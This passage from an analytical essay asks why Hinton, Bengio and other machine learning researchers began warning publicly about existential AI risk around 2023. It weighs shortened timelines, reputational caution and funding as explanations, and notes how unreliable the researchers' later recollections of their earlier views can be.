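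Bengio guessed that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from about 0.1% to 5%, which may help reconcile the public shift with the surveys. In Grace's 2023 round, 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is the same order of magnitude. If 5% of the field raised their estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome from 2% to 30% and everyone else's stayed the same, the mean would rise by 1.4 percentage points and the median would barely move. Newspapers would still report a dramatic change if the 5% included Hinton and Bengio.

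### Why the shift is a weak test

Between November 2022 and May 2023, several conditions that might have kept senior academics quiet changed at about the same time. Human-level AI seemed closer, AI systems could do far more, journalists were interested in the danger, and famous colleagues and company heads had said the danger was real. A professor who first spoke up in June 2023 could have been responding to any of these changes.

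An example with invented numbers shows why it can be hard to tell why a professor had stayed quiet. Suppose she had a 60% chance of speaking up by the end of June 2023, whether she had stayed quiet because she thought advanced AI was far off or because she feared for her reputation. Her speaking up by then would not help us choose between the two explanations. Now suppose she had a 20% chance of speaking up in March, before Hinton left Google, if she had just shortened her timeline, but only a 4% chance if she was waiting for somebody eminent to go first. Speaking up that early would favor the timeline explanation by a factor of five.

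Early dates are therefore more informative than late ones. Bengio signed the pause letter more than a month before Hinton resigned, so he was not waiting for Hinton's resignation. Russell signed the same letter, so Bengio was not acting alone, but a Turing Award winner has less need than most people for the protection of others' support. By 2026 the order of events reveals very little about reputation, because a professor who spoke up for the first time in a month like that September was joining many others. That month Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, wrote a viral post about his colleagues' fears, and within days *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) described a surge in public fear of extinction.

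The order of events also helps in judging the role of money. LawZero's $30 million arrived two years after Bengio began his warnings. According to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), the foundation Good Ventures gave $700,000 for Hinton's safety work in January 2026, nearly three years after he began campaigning in earnest. These gifts cannot have caused the original warnings, unless both men expected them years ahead. They could help explain why such warnings continue and why younger researchers find it easier to join in. The incidents of 2026 also came too late to have influenced anyone in 2023.

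Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, worked in the same specialty and could all use ChatGPT, but only Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. LeCun differed from them in at least two other ways. He worked for a large AI company throughout 2023, and he had rejected Russell's argument before ChatGPT existed, while Hinton had partly accepted it by 2015 and Bengio by 2019. Three people are too few to tell which difference mattered.

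The signatories of the 2015 open letter would make a larger group to study. A researcher could record the employer, past remarks about timelines and opinion of Russell's argument for every full professor of machine learning who signed it, then check which of them signed the extinction statement eight years later. If those with company jobs signed the statement as often as the rest, employers would seem less important. The comparison would still miss people who disliked the 2015 letter and later changed their minds.

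Comparing public with anonymous statements helps distinguish a change of belief from a new willingness to speak. Public warnings from senior people became much more common between 2022 and 2023, while anonymous estimates of the risk stayed flat or fell. This could be because researchers had mainly become freer to say what they already thought. It could also be because a few eminent people had changed their minds and most of the field had not, since a few people barely affect the results of a survey of thousands. Interviews with the people who gave the warnings would distinguish these explanations, if their memories were reliable.

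Hinton's later account of his earlier views may not be reliable. According to Shivaune Field, he said in Toronto in 2026 that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. Yet in 2015 he doubted that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. He repeated this doubt in Toronto, saying there were "not many examples in nature" of such control. He may have been describing the field's general attitude, or his own in earlier decades, but anyone who had only the 2026 account would conclude that he had never doubted the outcome before.

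Bengio's recollections also vary. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he has been interested in the topic for about a decade, but he told Lovely that he had not paid much attention to his student's worries over the same period. "The topic" may include discrimination and other social harms, which he had certainly discussed. Neither man has an obvious reason to mislead, but people who have changed their minds tend to remember their old opinions in light of what they now know. Krueger's emails from Montreal and the interviews from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of what these researchers thought than anything they have said since 2023.
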